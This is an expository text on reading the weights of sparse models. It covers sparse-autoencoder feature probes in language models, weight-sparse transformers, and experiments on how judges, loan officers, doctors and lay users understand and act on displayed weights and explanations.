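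For point scores, the range of an attribute's weight should be given in log-odds. Irregular shape gets 4 points on both mammography scores, but each point adds 0.305 to the log-odds on the original and 0.319 on the alternative, so its weight ranges from 1.22 to 1.27.

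## Reading weights when the inputs are features inside a neural network

Unlike the attributes of a risk score, the quantities inside a neural network do not have names in advance. As a language model processes a text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers, for example to detect whether a text is about Italy. Probes are often accurate, but a reader can learn very little from an ordinary probe's weights, because it gives weight to nearly all the activations and a single activation usually helps to represent many unrelated things.

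A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a few active features, drawn from a set of thousands or even a million. These features are easier to name than the activations. An analyst can fit a sparse classifier to them and read its weights the same way as those of a risk score, but it is much less certain what each feature represents.

### Building a probe from a few features

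Call the list of activations x and the feature values z₁, z₂, …, zₘ. The autoencoder computes the feature values from x and then tries to rebuild x from them:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b and dⱼ are fixed lists of numbers as long as x, and dⱼ is the direction of feature j. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most feature values at zero. It uses no labels, so nobody chooses in advance which concepts the features will represent.

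Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built probes from such features as follows:

1. Run the language model on labelled texts and record one layer's activations at the last token.
2. Convert the activations into feature values with an existing autoencoder.
3. For each feature, take the absolute difference between its average values in the two classes, and keep the k features with the largest differences.
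4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those k features.

They mostly used Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, autoencoders with between 16,000 and a million features, and a k of 16 or 128. Because step 3 tests each feature separately, it will usually discard a suppressor. It also favours features that take large values, since the differences are not standardised.

Zero is a natural reference for a feature's contribution, because most features are inactive in most texts. But a feature's unit is arbitrary. Doubling its values and halving its direction vector would leave the rebuilt activations unchanged but halve its weight in the probe.

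The sign of a weight also has to be interpreted carefully. In most autoencoders, feature values cannot be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK* that a concept with two poles, such as male and female, then splits into separate features. A sparse probe may need only one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the best single feature for deciding whether a historical figure was male responds to references to women, so a probe has to give it a negative weight. Zhu and colleagues' autoencoder allows negative values. One of its features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", so a reader has to know the sign of the feature's value as well as the sign of the weight.

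Two related designs avoid the separate probe. The last layer of many neural networks is a linear classifier, and refitting it with an L1 penalty makes it sparse. Its weights are then part of the network's own calculation. In a concept bottleneck model, developers choose named concepts before training, and the network predicts the outcome from those. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast this with sparse autoencoders, which find their concepts during training. A bottleneck model's names are therefore less of a guess, but it can use only concepts that someone thought of.

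### Accuracy compared with ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested feature probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared the probes with five standard methods applied to the full activations, including logistic regression with a ridge penalty. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, once with feature probes among the candidates and once without. They picked a feature probe for 14 tasks, but including the probes as candidates slightly lowered the average AUC on the test data. Feature probes also did not help when training cases were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

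Kantamneni and colleagues compared feature probes directly with ordinary probes, and the feature probes won on only 2.2% of the datasets. An earlier study had found a slight advantage for feature probes on one dataset, using features from all the tokens in a text instead of only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used all the tokens, feature probes won on 19.6% of the datasets. That share fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way of combining tokens too.

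Peng and colleagues explain such results by pointing out that an autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain more information about a text than the activations do. The imperfect reconstruction shows that some information is lost, though the loss can be small. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.63% for probes on autoencoder features and 95.62% for probes on the activations, across eight text-classification tasks with a smaller Gemma 2 model.

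Restricting the probe to a handful of features can reduce its performance much more. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that estimates the direction each neutrino came from, using simulated flashes of light in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. The network summarises each event in 256 activations, which the researchers' autoencoder converts into 1,024 features. A linear probe on all 256 activations distinguished the events with the largest direction errors from those with the smallest, with an AUC of 0.925. A classifier given five simple measurements, such as the number of light pulses and their total charge, reached 0.787. No single feature passed the researchers' validation tests for this task.

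They also measured how many features it takes to predict other properties of an event. The middle columns give the share of variation a linear model explains on new events.

| Property | All activations | All features | Best single feature | Features needed for 90% of the all-feature result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
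| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

The search added features one at a time, so smaller sets might perform equally well. Even so, a probe with five features would probably miss much of what the network represents about these properties. A low score for a probe with few features is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the information.

### The name of a feature is a hypothesis

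An autoencoder's features have only numbers, so a language model usually names them. The model receives texts in which a feature is highly active and texts in which it is not, and describes what the first group has in common.

These names can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who trusted that label would have wrongly concluded that the probe uses researchers' names to recognise Italian places.

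A feature's name can also be right but incomplete. One feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A probe's weight on this feature would therefore reflect its use of the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room in any language.

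Some cases remain ambiguous. A feature labelled as responding to strings of numbers could pick out headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUC of 0.782. The label may be wrong, or headlines from those years may use numbers differently, and the weight would be the same in either case.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested their feature names more strictly. One of their features separates bright, clean events from dim ones dominated by noise-prone signals, with an AUC of 0.91. To check that the feature did not just track pulse count, they compared events matched on pulse count, charge and direction, and the AUC fell to 0.79 in the strictest comparison. Only two of the seven leading candidates for a "clean event" feature passed such checks. The researchers also added artificial noise to the simulated events, and the bright-clean feature became less active, as expected from its name.

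Physicists have an advantage here because they can measure brightness and noise directly. The equivalent for text would be to have people label new examples for the named concept and to test the feature on paraphrases and translations. A report on a feature probe should at least show some of the texts each feature's name is based on.

### Features change when the autoencoder is retrained

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting values can end up with different features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with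 about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

It is odd that the most important features should be the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activations, which cause a single direction to account for up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer. An autoencoder can rebuild a signal along one direction in many ways. Suppose the signal is (10, 0):

- One feature with direction (1, 0) and value 10 rebuilds it exactly.
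- So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a value of 8.33, because their second components cancel.

An autoencoder that limits only the number of active features does not favor the single feature if both solutions fit within the limit, so different runs learn different combinations. Removing one feature of the pair leaves (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), which makes the predictions worse and the feature look important.

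An L1 penalty on the feature values favours the single feature, because its value is 10 while the pair's values add up to 16.7. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the shared portion of the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the shared portion, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But across all features, only 44% to 68% had a match in another run, so an ordinary feature in a probe may still be specific to one autoencoder.

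A high reconstruction score does not rule out these problems. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for the language model Qwen 2.5 explained 99.96% of the variation in the activations but missed a third of the variation outside the dominant direction. A more direct check is to replace the original activations with the rebuilt ones and see whether the language model still predicts text as well. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive guarantees from this kind of check in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), but explicitly do not extend them to the meaning or causal role of individual features.

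Selection frequencies from half-samples don't reflect this source of instability if every half-sample uses the same autoencoder, so the analyst also has to repeat the work with several autoencoders and match their features by direction or behaviour. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this with four autoencoders. A version of the bright-clean feature appeared in all four and passed every control in three. The feature for noise-dominated events passed in only one.

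### A feature can predict an answer without causing it

A non-zero weight shows that the probe uses a feature, but the network produced its output without the probe. To find out whether the network uses the feature, researchers change the feature while the network runs. For example, they can remove feature j by subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the activations, then run the remaining layers.

The neutrino network gives a particularly clear result because two small output networks, or heads, take the same 256 activations as input. One estimates the neutrino's direction, and the other is trained to predict the size of the error in that estimate.

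| Features removed | Change in the direction error | Change in the logarithm of the predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features that respond to clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features that respond to noise-dominated events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

For comparison, replacing all the activations with their averages moved the estimated direction by 56°. The bright-clean feature therefore has almost no influence on the direction, but removing it raises the predicted error by roughly a third. A probe would show the feature to be equally informative in both cases. Anyone who claims that "the network uses this feature" has to specify for which output.

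Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, audited features that predict when a language model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They used two small Gemma 3 models and eight sets of questions. Classifiers on the features distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715, and confident wrong answers from confident right ones with an AUC of 0.739.

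The researchers then screened out features that might be responding to the format. They scored each feature on how much it depended on the letter of the correct answer, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text, and dropped any feature that ranked in the top fifth on any of the four. They chose 55 of the remaining features and changed them one at a time, by removing the feature, setting it to its average or increasing it. The table shows the results of changes made at the question and the answer options.

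| Features | Interventions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 41,280 | 35 | 36 |
| Random | 28,545 | 8 | 13 |

Changing the selected features one at a time corrected 0.189% of the answers that were initially wrong, compared with 0.058% for random features. Chance would not easily explain this difference, so the selected features have some influence. But the changes made as many correct answers wrong as they corrected, and the direction of their effect was unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. Changing one feature at a time could miss an effect that many features produce together, but these results do not support calling any selected feature the cause of an error.

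Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false answers. Its classifier had an AUC of 0.775, but classifiers using randomly chosen features reached 0.761, so careful selection added little. Of the 711 features with non-zero weights, 95.5% failed the format screen. This partly reflects how strict the screen is, since 59% of all features would fail it if the four scores were independent. Changing HalluSAE's features at the end of the prompt shifted the model's preferences among the answers more than ten times as far as changing the selected features there. However, it did not correct detectably more errors.

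### New combinations of concepts

An accurate probe can also rely on a pattern that no longer holds when familiar concepts occur in a new combination. Barin-Pacela and colleagues connect this to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has activations. A network can do this because only a few concepts are active at once.

A small example based on their set-up shows the problem. Three concepts have strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, and the network stores them in two activations:

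x = z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.5z₃

y = 0.87z₂ − 0.87z₃

The probe has to detect whether z₁, the strength of the first concept, is above 0.5. In the training data, the first concept sometimes occurs with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third never occur together. The score x + 0.58y equals z₁ − z₃, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every training case correctly. If a new case combines the first and third concepts, with z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the score is only 0.3, and the probe wrongly classifies z₁ as below 0.5. If the strengths are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the probe's accuracy on this new combination is 62.5%.

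If at most two concepts are active, each pair produces activations in its own third of the plane, so a method that first works out which pair is active can still recover the strengths exactly. A linear probe cannot do this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active, a suitable nonlinear method needs about 920 activations and a linear one needs about 20,000, while a typical layer has 4,096.

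In simulations, sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on new combinations, even though they are nonlinear. A slower method, which solves a new optimisation problem for every case, was right about 97% of the time when the researchers gave it the concepts' true directions. When it had to learn the directions itself, it was right 92% of the time with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the ordinary probe, but with more concepts than that, it did worse than the probe. Using the slower method with an autoencoder's directions did not help, which suggests that autoencoders fail mainly because they learn the wrong directions.

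All of this evidence comes from artificial data. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in real text, so nobody has measured how often language-model probes fail this way. In the tests on real text, the slower method averaged 95.79%, barely above the ordinary probe's 95.62%.

### A source of hypotheses

Peng and colleagues accept that autoencoders often do worse than simple methods at detecting an already named concept, but argue that autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for. An ordinary probe can test whether headlines about protests attract more readers, but only if someone thinks of protests first. In work they describe, researchers trained an autoencoder on headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an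 autoencoder.

A wrong name does limited damage when researchers use a feature to suggest a hypothesis that they then test. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests do well, researchers can label which headlines are about protests and test the claim without the feature. If the name was wrong, the claim will probably fail the test.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries. A feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences repeatedly disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models then suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In another dataset, a feature that mostly responds to punctuation separated AI-written from human texts with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers later showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed both problems, though the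 features were more convenient because many already had names and examples online.

The case against reading a feature probe as an account of the network is much stronger. The feature names may be wrong, the features may not recur, and the network may not use them for the output in question. A large weight is a good reason to investigate a feature, but a report that claims the network relies on that feature should also include the result of changing it inside the network, compared with changing random features that are active about as often.

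### Reading the network's own weights

Another approach is to make the network itself sparse. A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained so that most of its weights are exactly zero. The remaining weights are part of the network's own calculation, so there is no separate probe or autoencoder to misread. But they are much harder to interpret than the weights of a risk score, because each one connects two internal quantities that have no names.

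Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the predictions change most, and have a language model describe what those places have in common as a short program. The program marks positions in a text, such as those near words like "called" and "shouted".

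A description is tested by keeping the weight only at the positions it marks, then only at the unmarked positions. Each result is compared with the rise in loss when the weight is removed everywhere. Suppose that rise is 0.010. If keeping the weight only at the marked positions reduces the rise to 0.002, those positions recover 80% of the effect. If keeping it only at the unmarked positions reduces the rise to 0.009, they recover 10%. A description passes if the marked positions recover at least 75%, the unmarked positions recover at most 25%, and it marks no more than half of the text.

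| Network | Weights that pass on the text used to write the description | Weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, trained on short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

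The percentages are shares of a sample of non-zero weights, so the many zeros do not inflate them. The two story models are the fairest comparison, since they differ mainly in sparsity. The first column shows that a plausible description can easily fit the text it came from, even in a dense network where almost no descriptions pass further tests. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse networks passed the strictest test.

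These weights have a firmer causal basis than a feature probe's, because the test changes the network itself. But even in the better network, 85% of the sampled weights have no reliable short description. A description that passes identifies where a weight matters, but not what it contributes there or how it works with other weights. The method also requires a network trained to be sparse, so it cannot explain the dense language models that most people use.

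## Testing whether people understand and use displayed weights

A correct list of weights can still distract or mislead the person who has to use it. Researchers test three abilities separately:

- predicting the model's output for a case
- following the model when it is right
- noticing when the model is wrong and correcting for it

A display can help people accept correct advice while making them worse at rejecting wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with advice from a language model. When a citation supported the advice, they were more likely to adopt correct recommendations (77%, against 34% without a citation) but much less likely to resist wrong ones (35%, against 92%). Measuring only how often the physicians followed the advice would have made citations look like a clear success.

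### Four experiments with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 members of the US public, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Its weights were therefore in dollars, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

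One version of the model used only those two attributes. The other added six, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the values of all eight attributes, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so differences in behaviour came from the display.

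Participants practised on 10 apartments and then judged 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The second experiment repeated the first with prices divided by 10, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere.

| Ability | What the researchers compared | First experiment (1,250 people) | Second experiment (750 people) |
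|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Two visible weights with the other displays | Better with two visible weights (t(994) = −12.06) | Better with two visible weights (t(594) = −10.41) |
| Following the model on typical apartments | Two visible weights with eight hidden ones | No significant difference (p = 0.5) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |
| Correcting a gross error | Visible weights with hidden ones | Smaller corrections with visible weights (p = 0.003) | Smaller corrections with visible weights (p < 0.001) |

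The t-value of −12.06 means that people who saw two weights predicted the model's output more closely by about 12 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. But they did not follow the model more closely in their own price estimates, although doing so would have improved them. On typical apartments, people with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

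The gross error concerned an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. A sensible user would go well below that prediction, but people who saw the weights stayed closer to it than people who did not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, but the estimates of people who saw the weights were further from the actual price.

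### Why visible weights can hide an error

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they heard that there would be a model, and then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the revisions with a standard quantity called the weight of advice, which has nothing to do with the model's weights:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

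Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and ends at $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the model with two visible weights and the model with eight hidden ones (p = 0.21). This time, visible weights did not make people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.85).

The researchers suggest that the cause is information overload, in which the extra numbers keep people from noticing the apartment's details. Someone who has already estimated the price has probably noticed the three bathrooms. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view, could also have contributed. In the first two experiments, people estimated the price while looking at their own guess of the model's output. Those who could not see the weights often guessed too low an output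 for the unusual apartment, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the missing bedrooms. These low guesses may have pulled their price estimates down, towards a more sensible value.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guess and used only the two-attribute model. For two unusual apartments, half the participants saw a red message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, people shown the weights again corrected the model less than people who weren't (p < 0.001 for both apartments). People who saw the message corrected the model more, and showing the weights no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.996 and p = 0.10).

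Anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained when nobody made a guess. Overload is possible, but two numbers are not much to take in. The two weights may have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from bedrooms, which that model ignored. Or a visible calculation may have made a high price look justified. A message that names the problem would counteract any of these, so the experiment is better evidence for the remedy than for any one explanation. The message also appeared only where the model was badly wrong, so we don't know how people would react to a warning when the model is right.

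Visible weights did help the researchers find errors. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. The experiments tested only whether weights help people who are working through a series of cases, which is a different task from looking for a model's weaknesses.

### Predicting a change in probability

A classifier's weights are harder to use than weights in dollars, because the same weight changes the probability by different amounts in different cases. Dervovic and colleagues tested how well AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan could cope with this. They invited 101 people and analysed the answers of 36.

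Each question showed the weights of a small logistic regression and its straight-line approximation, along with both models' outputs for one case. Participants said whether a given change in one attribute would raise or lower each output, and whether the output would change by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They judged direction correctly slightly more often with the straight-line version (95% confidence interval 3 to 16 percentage points). For size, the advantage was 23 to 50 points, and the most common answer for the logistic regression was "don't know".

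However, the participants did not know what kind of models they were seeing. Even an expert cannot convert the weights into probabilities without knowing that they are in log-odds. The study also tested bare weights rather than a points card with its table of risks, and it tested only the first of the three abilities.

Most participants said neither model was easier to use, despite the large difference in their results, so asking users which display they prefer would have missed most of the benefit.

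### Challenging a wrong credit decision

In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) found the opposite mismatch, with people more confident and less accurate. In their experiment, 8,860 adults accepted or challenged five credit decisions. The decisions came from a small decision tree, so the explanations showed the importance and direction of attributes instead of weights.

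Everyone saw the applicant's profile. The baseline group also saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but did not learn how the algorithm used the data. The table shows the baseline results and the differences from them in percentage points.

| | Baseline | Importance and direction of the attributes used | The same, plus averages and data sources | The same, plus the exact rule |
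|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Noticed wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Noticed that the rule relied too much on one attribute | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Noticed that the rule ignored a relevant attribute | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

In the last type of error, the algorithm rejected an applicant with an income of £280,000 because its rule did not use income. About half of the baseline group challenged this decision, but only about three in ten of those who saw the exact rule did. People with more detailed explanations understood the rule better, as they were 16 to 18 points more likely to identify the most important attribute, but they were worse at seeing what was wrong with it.

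Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. More information may make an error harder to find, or a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed the rule instead of whether the rule makes sense. The second reason fits the pattern better, because people who saw explanations still challenged the rejection based on wrong data at least as often as the baseline group did. They could find that error by comparing the stated data with the profile, but this check would not reveal a bad rule.

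The researchers judged which rejections were wrong using their own simplified predictions of missed payments, and a lender might disagree with those judgments. But that disagreement would not explain why the answers varied with the display.

### Judges, loan officers and doctors

The closest test of how professionals use an actual point score is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues gave a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment in a random selection of bail hearings. This score uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history, to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings with the score and 69.9% without it, but they were no more accurate with the score.

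More agreement was not obviously desirable here, since the score alone tended to do worse than the judge. One reason was that it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble after release. The trial compared decisions made with and without the score, so it does not show what the judge would have done if shown the score but not the points. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research on such tools in *Man and machine* and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

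Experiments with loan evaluators were more encouraging. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much information evaluators received and whether they received explanations. Evaluators who had both extensive information and explanations achieved a lower default rate than the algorithm alone, while those who had only one of the two did not improve on the algorithm's decisions.

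Extra facts about an applicant differ from extra facts about a model, so this result does not necessarily contradict the overload explanation. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators connected new details with ones they had overlooked, and used them to correct the algorithm. The apartment buyers also had facts that the two-attribute model lacked, but they were not professionals, and nothing prompted them to use those facts until the red message appeared.

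*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports that evaluators were better at choosing when to disagree with an algorithm if its own reasons seemed to contradict each other. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that showing the reasons made evaluators' overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. Too many overrides made the results worse.

The results for doctors are mixed:

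- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 82.7% with predictions and explanations, against 79.9% with predictions alone. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse.
- *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.
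- In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions before and after seeing advice. They accepted it more readily with a clinical explanation than with a list of attribute contributions or no explanation.
- In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showing the importance of each attribute did not significantly increase the use of the advice. Several participants thought the listed attributes were physiologically implausible.

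The last two studies measured whether doctors accepted advice, but accepting advice helps only if the advice is right. Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a study of skin diagnosis in which wrong advice lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, and by 21.1% when it came with a written explanation. Primary care physicians were more likely to resist explanations that conflicted with their own judgement.

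The studies give little reason to expect that an explanation alone will help people find a flaw in a model. The main exception is the loan experiments, where evaluators had both relevant facts and signs of inconsistency to work with. None of the studies compared visible with hidden weights among professionals using a sparse score, so advice on displaying such scores has to rely on related cases.

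### Choosing what to display

Two visible weights were easier to use than eight. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. On typical apartments, they also followed the model least closely and made the largest errors in estimating prices. Nobody tested numbers between two and eight. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (Profitlich and Sonntag, 2019) describes a program that lets doctors build their own point scores, with a target of five to seven attributes. This is a reasonable range, but clinicians were still testing the program when the paper was written.

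Even when the list of weights is short, users should see the full case record. In the credit experiment, the relevant fact was an income that the rule ignored, and in the apartment experiments it was the number of bedrooms. A user who sees only the attributes in the score cannot catch the errors that such facts would reveal.

**Whether the user should judge first.** The third apartment experiment suggests that making an estimate before seeing the model's prediction keeps people from overlooking unusual details, but it differed from the other experiments in several ways and did not test this step separately. A first estimate also stops being independent once users know the weights. In a pilot, people estimated each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it, but they had already seen the weights on earlier apartments. Those shown two weights gave first estimates closer to the predictions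 they had not yet seen. A doctor who knows a card by heart will probably do the same. So asking for a first estimate makes most sense with new users, or before they see any points.

A warning about an unusual case should name the unusual combination, as the red message did. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that loan officers could use only a small part of the useful figures, but treated striking ones, such as large jumps in cash flow, as red flags for where to ask further questions.

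Some checks need no statistics. If a nurse ticks both "circumscribed" and "spiculated" for a single margin on the mammography card, the points still add up with no sign of the error, so the program should ask for a correction. For rarer combinations, it can count the training cases with similar values and warn the user if there were very few. The check should include recorded attributes that are not in the score. Overly frequent warnings may lose their effect, so developers should also measure how users respond to them when the score is right.

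**When to show the weights.** With a paper card, users need the points to calculate the total. Software can show the total first and the points on request. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) recommend this kind of design after testing a program that rated the mood of a text with a linear model of 600 words. Users expected a version that coloured each word by its weight to work better than one that showed only an overall rating, but they changed their minds after trying both. Some comments suggested that the colours were distracting. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals also preferred a quick chart with further detail on demand.

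Some people will not ask for an explanation when they need one. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the model's predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal a penalty for women or non-white borrowers. A lender should not rely on each loan officer to look for attributes that raise fairness concerns.

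### A minimal test before deployment

An organisation can test a display on past cases with known outcomes, without affecting anyone's treatment or loan. The following plan needs about 60 participants, drawn from the people who will use the score.

1. Choose 24 cases, 16 that the score classifies correctly and eight that it gets wrong. Include some errors caused by wrong data and some caused by a fact the score ignores.
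2. Assign half of the users at random to see the points and the risk, and the other half to see only the risk. Keep the cases and all other information the same.
3. For each case, ask for a decision before showing the score and again afterwards.
4. At the end, change one attribute in a few cases and ask what the new risk would be.

Step 4 tests whether users can predict the output. Their final decisions on the 16 correctly classified cases show whether they follow the score when it is right, and those on the other eight show whether they catch its errors. Their first decisions show how many of the right answers they would have reached anyway. Separate groups are better than showing everyone both displays, because people remember weights they have seen.

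The eight errors are more than users would normally meet, so the two results have to be weighted by how often the score is right in practice. Suppose the test gives these invented results:

| | Risk only | Points and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision correct when the score is right | 85% | 88% |
| Final decision correct when the score is wrong | 50% | 40% |
| Overall, if the score is right in 90% of cases | 81.5% | 83.2% |
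| Overall, if the score is right in 70% of cases | 74.5% | 73.6% |

Showing the points is better if the score is right in more than about 77% of cases, assuming all mistakes are equally serious. If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, the organisation should count the two kinds of mistake separately.

With 30 users per group and eight wrong cases per user, the margin of error for the difference in caught errors is at least ±9 percentage points. A study this size can detect a drop as large as the 18 to 20 points that Belton and colleagues found with the exact rule, but probably not a drop of six points.

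Shuffling the points among the attributes can test whether users read them at all. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes showing clinicians ten cases with contributions shuffled in this way. A score's developers can do the same with a few extra past cases, leaving the total unchanged and telling the users afterwards. If users accept the shuffled explanations as readily as the real ones, the printed points are not helping them check the score.

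A live trial is harder because some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this by assigning cases at random to two groups. The share of applicants who would repay is then the same in both groups on average, so the group with more repaid loans must have fewer wrongful rejections.

Suppose each group has 500 applications. Without visible points, loan officers approve 300, of which 270 are repaid and 30 default. With visible points, they approve 310, of which 285 are repaid and 25 default. The second group has an estimated 15 fewer wrongful rejections and five fewer bad loans, or 20 fewer mistakes in 500 decisions. But this four-point improvement has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so a lender would need several thousand applications to confirm it.

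## Giving reasons to applicants, auditors and regulators

When a lender uses a sparse classifier to refuse a loan, the applicant, an auditor and a regulator may want different explanations. The applicant needs the reasons for one decision, in plain words, with enough detail to spot a wrong entry or plan a new application. The auditor needs the full rule and the data behind it, because discrimination and systematic errors only show up across many cases. The regulator needs evidence that the reasons in the lender's letters are the ones that led to the refusals.

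Printed weights make the regulator's task easier. An examiner can draw past refusals at random, add up the points from the recorded attributes, and compare the result with the decision and the refusal letter. If 300 refusals produce no mismatch, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all refusals have one. But this check doesn't test whether the recorded attributes are correct, so it would miss a late payment recorded against the wrong person.

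### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

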